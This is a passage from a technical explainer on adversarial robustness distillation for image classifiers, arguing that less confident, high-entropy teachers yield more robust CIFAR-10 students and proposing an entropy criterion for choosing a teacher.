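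The proof makes strong assumptions. It requires far more dimensions than images and only a handful of unlearnable images, whereas more than 10% of CIFAR-10 is unlearnable for a ResNet-18. It also assumes that the student has no access to $v$ instead of deriving this from the student's size. The predicted pattern still appeared in simulations with 200 images and 100 dimensions, which the proof does not cover.

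The effect also appeared in photographs. Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training sets in which up to 20% of the images were unlearnable for a ResNet-18. As that share grew, the student's robust test accuracy fell when it was trained with plain labels or with the Gowal model as teacher, but stayed stable with the Chen model. The student taught by the Chen model also never reached 100% robust accuracy on its training images, which suggests that it left some of them unlearned.

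A teacher can also harm a student of the same size. When a ResNet-18 learned from another ResNet-18, a teacher from the best epoch reduced overfitting, while one from the last epoch of the same training run made it worse. By then, the teacher had overfitted its training images. A teacher may therefore be confident because it detects a robust feature that the student can't, or because it has memorised the image. In either case, the student can match the target only by memorising.

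### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

If this account is right, a good teacher should be uncertain about the images that the student can't learn. Lee and Chung propose a way to check this before distillation:

1. Train one network of the student's architecture adversarially and keep its best epoch.
2. Collect the training images that it gets wrong under attack, as an approximation of the unlearnable set.
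3. Run each candidate teacher on these attacked images and choose the one whose outputs have the highest average entropy.

Across 19 CIFAR-10 teachers, the correlation between this entropy and the student's final robust accuracy was above 0.9. The teacher's own robust accuracy did not help identify a good teacher.

They then compared a low-entropy and a high-entropy teacher using five distillation methods. The low-entropy teacher is Gowal's Wide ResNet-70-16, with an entropy of 0.059 and a robust accuracy of 66.1%. The high-entropy teacher is Chen's Wide ResNet-34-20, with an entropy of 1.882 and a robust accuracy of 57.7%. If the probability outside the top class were spread evenly, these entropies would correspond to confidences of about 0.99 and 0.46. The table gives the students' accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training.

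| Method | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues' loss | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| Zi and colleagues' loss | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% |
| Mean | 40.68% | 50.59% |

The less robust teacher produces better students with every method, by 9.9 points on average. The choice of teacher matters more than the choice of method, since even the worst method with the less robust teacher does better than the best method with the more robust, low-entropy teacher.

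Part of this gap arises because the accuracies are reported at the end of training. Under PGD, the low-entropy teacher's students finish with a mean accuracy of 42.5%, down 7.2 points from their best epoch, while the other students finish at 55.0%, down only 0.5. At their best epochs, the gap was about 5.8 points instead of 12.5. Stopping early would close more than half of the gap, so late memorisation isn't the whole explanation.

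Changing the size of the attack also tests the theory. Under the theory, the teachers should become equally good at 2/255, where almost no images are unlearnable. At 8/255, a ResNet-18 student of Chen had a robust accuracy of 55.5% and a student of Gowal's Wide ResNet-28-10 had 41.9%. At 2/255, they had 80.2% and 79.5%, although a weaker attack also makes the whole task easier.

### Accurate probabilities and useful targets

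In the two-feature model, the confident teacher's probabilities are correct. An unlearnable image contains $v$, which determines its label, so its posterior is close to 1. The uncertain teacher's 0.5 is a poor estimate of this posterior, but it is the better target for the student.

The value 0.5 is also a correct probability, but for a student that can't use $v$. Each label applies to half of the unlearnable images, and the noise is independent of the label. The best target for this student is the probability of the class given the features it can use. The robust classifier in the earlier two-feature example likewise gave the correct probability given $x_1$ alone.

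With unlimited data, a confident teacher would do no harm here, because its targets for the two labels would average to 0.5 and no noise pattern would predict the label. It does harm when the training set is limited, because every noise pattern then identifies a single image. This is a problem of variance, but Menon and colleagues' measure of a teacher would not detect it, because their bound penalises distance from the full posterior and so favours the confident teacher.

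This makes Goldblum and colleagues' conjecture less useful in practice. A robust teacher may well estimate class probabilities better on attacked images, but those estimates aren't always better targets for a small student.

### Would it help to calibrate the teacher first?

Whether calibrating the teacher softens its targets depends on which images we use. The Gowal and Bartoldson teachers are right on about 99% of the training images perturbed to attack a student, so a confidence of 0.99 on those images is already about right, and calibrating on them would change very little. The teachers are probably wrong more often on held-out images, so fitting a temperature on those would soften the targets.

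Softer targets could well help the student, but the amount of softening that helps it most is not necessarily the amount that calibrates the teacher. For example, if a teacher gives one class a probability of 0.993 and spreads the rest evenly over nine others, a temperature of 3.5 lowers its confidence to 0.46, about the level of the high-entropy teacher. If the teacher is right on 99% of such images, it is then underconfident by more than 0.5.

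A single temperature would also soften the targets for learnable images, where the student benefits from a clear answer, as much as those for unlearnable ones. SAAD and the entropy criterion both rely on differences between images, which a single temperature can't create.

The existing temperature experiments don't settle this. Zhu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 100 with Goldblum and colleagues' loss, and the lowest gave the best accuracy under PGD, 55.81% compared with 51.36% at a temperature of 1. But they applied the temperature to both networks, so the student still learns the teacher's normal confidence. Zhou and Pei softened only the teacher's outputs, which helped, but their teacher was naturally trained. Dong and colleagues almost eliminated robust overfitting when they fitted soft labels from a robust network to held-out attacked images, so calibration on held-out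 images looks promising.

A simple experiment would be to distil from the low-entropy Gowal teacher at several temperatures, applied only to the teacher, including the temperature that calibrates it on held-out adversarial images generated against the student. A suitable temperature should close most of the ten-point gap to Chen if the problem is the teacher's general level of confidence, but most of the gap should remain if it matters more which images the teacher is uncertain about.
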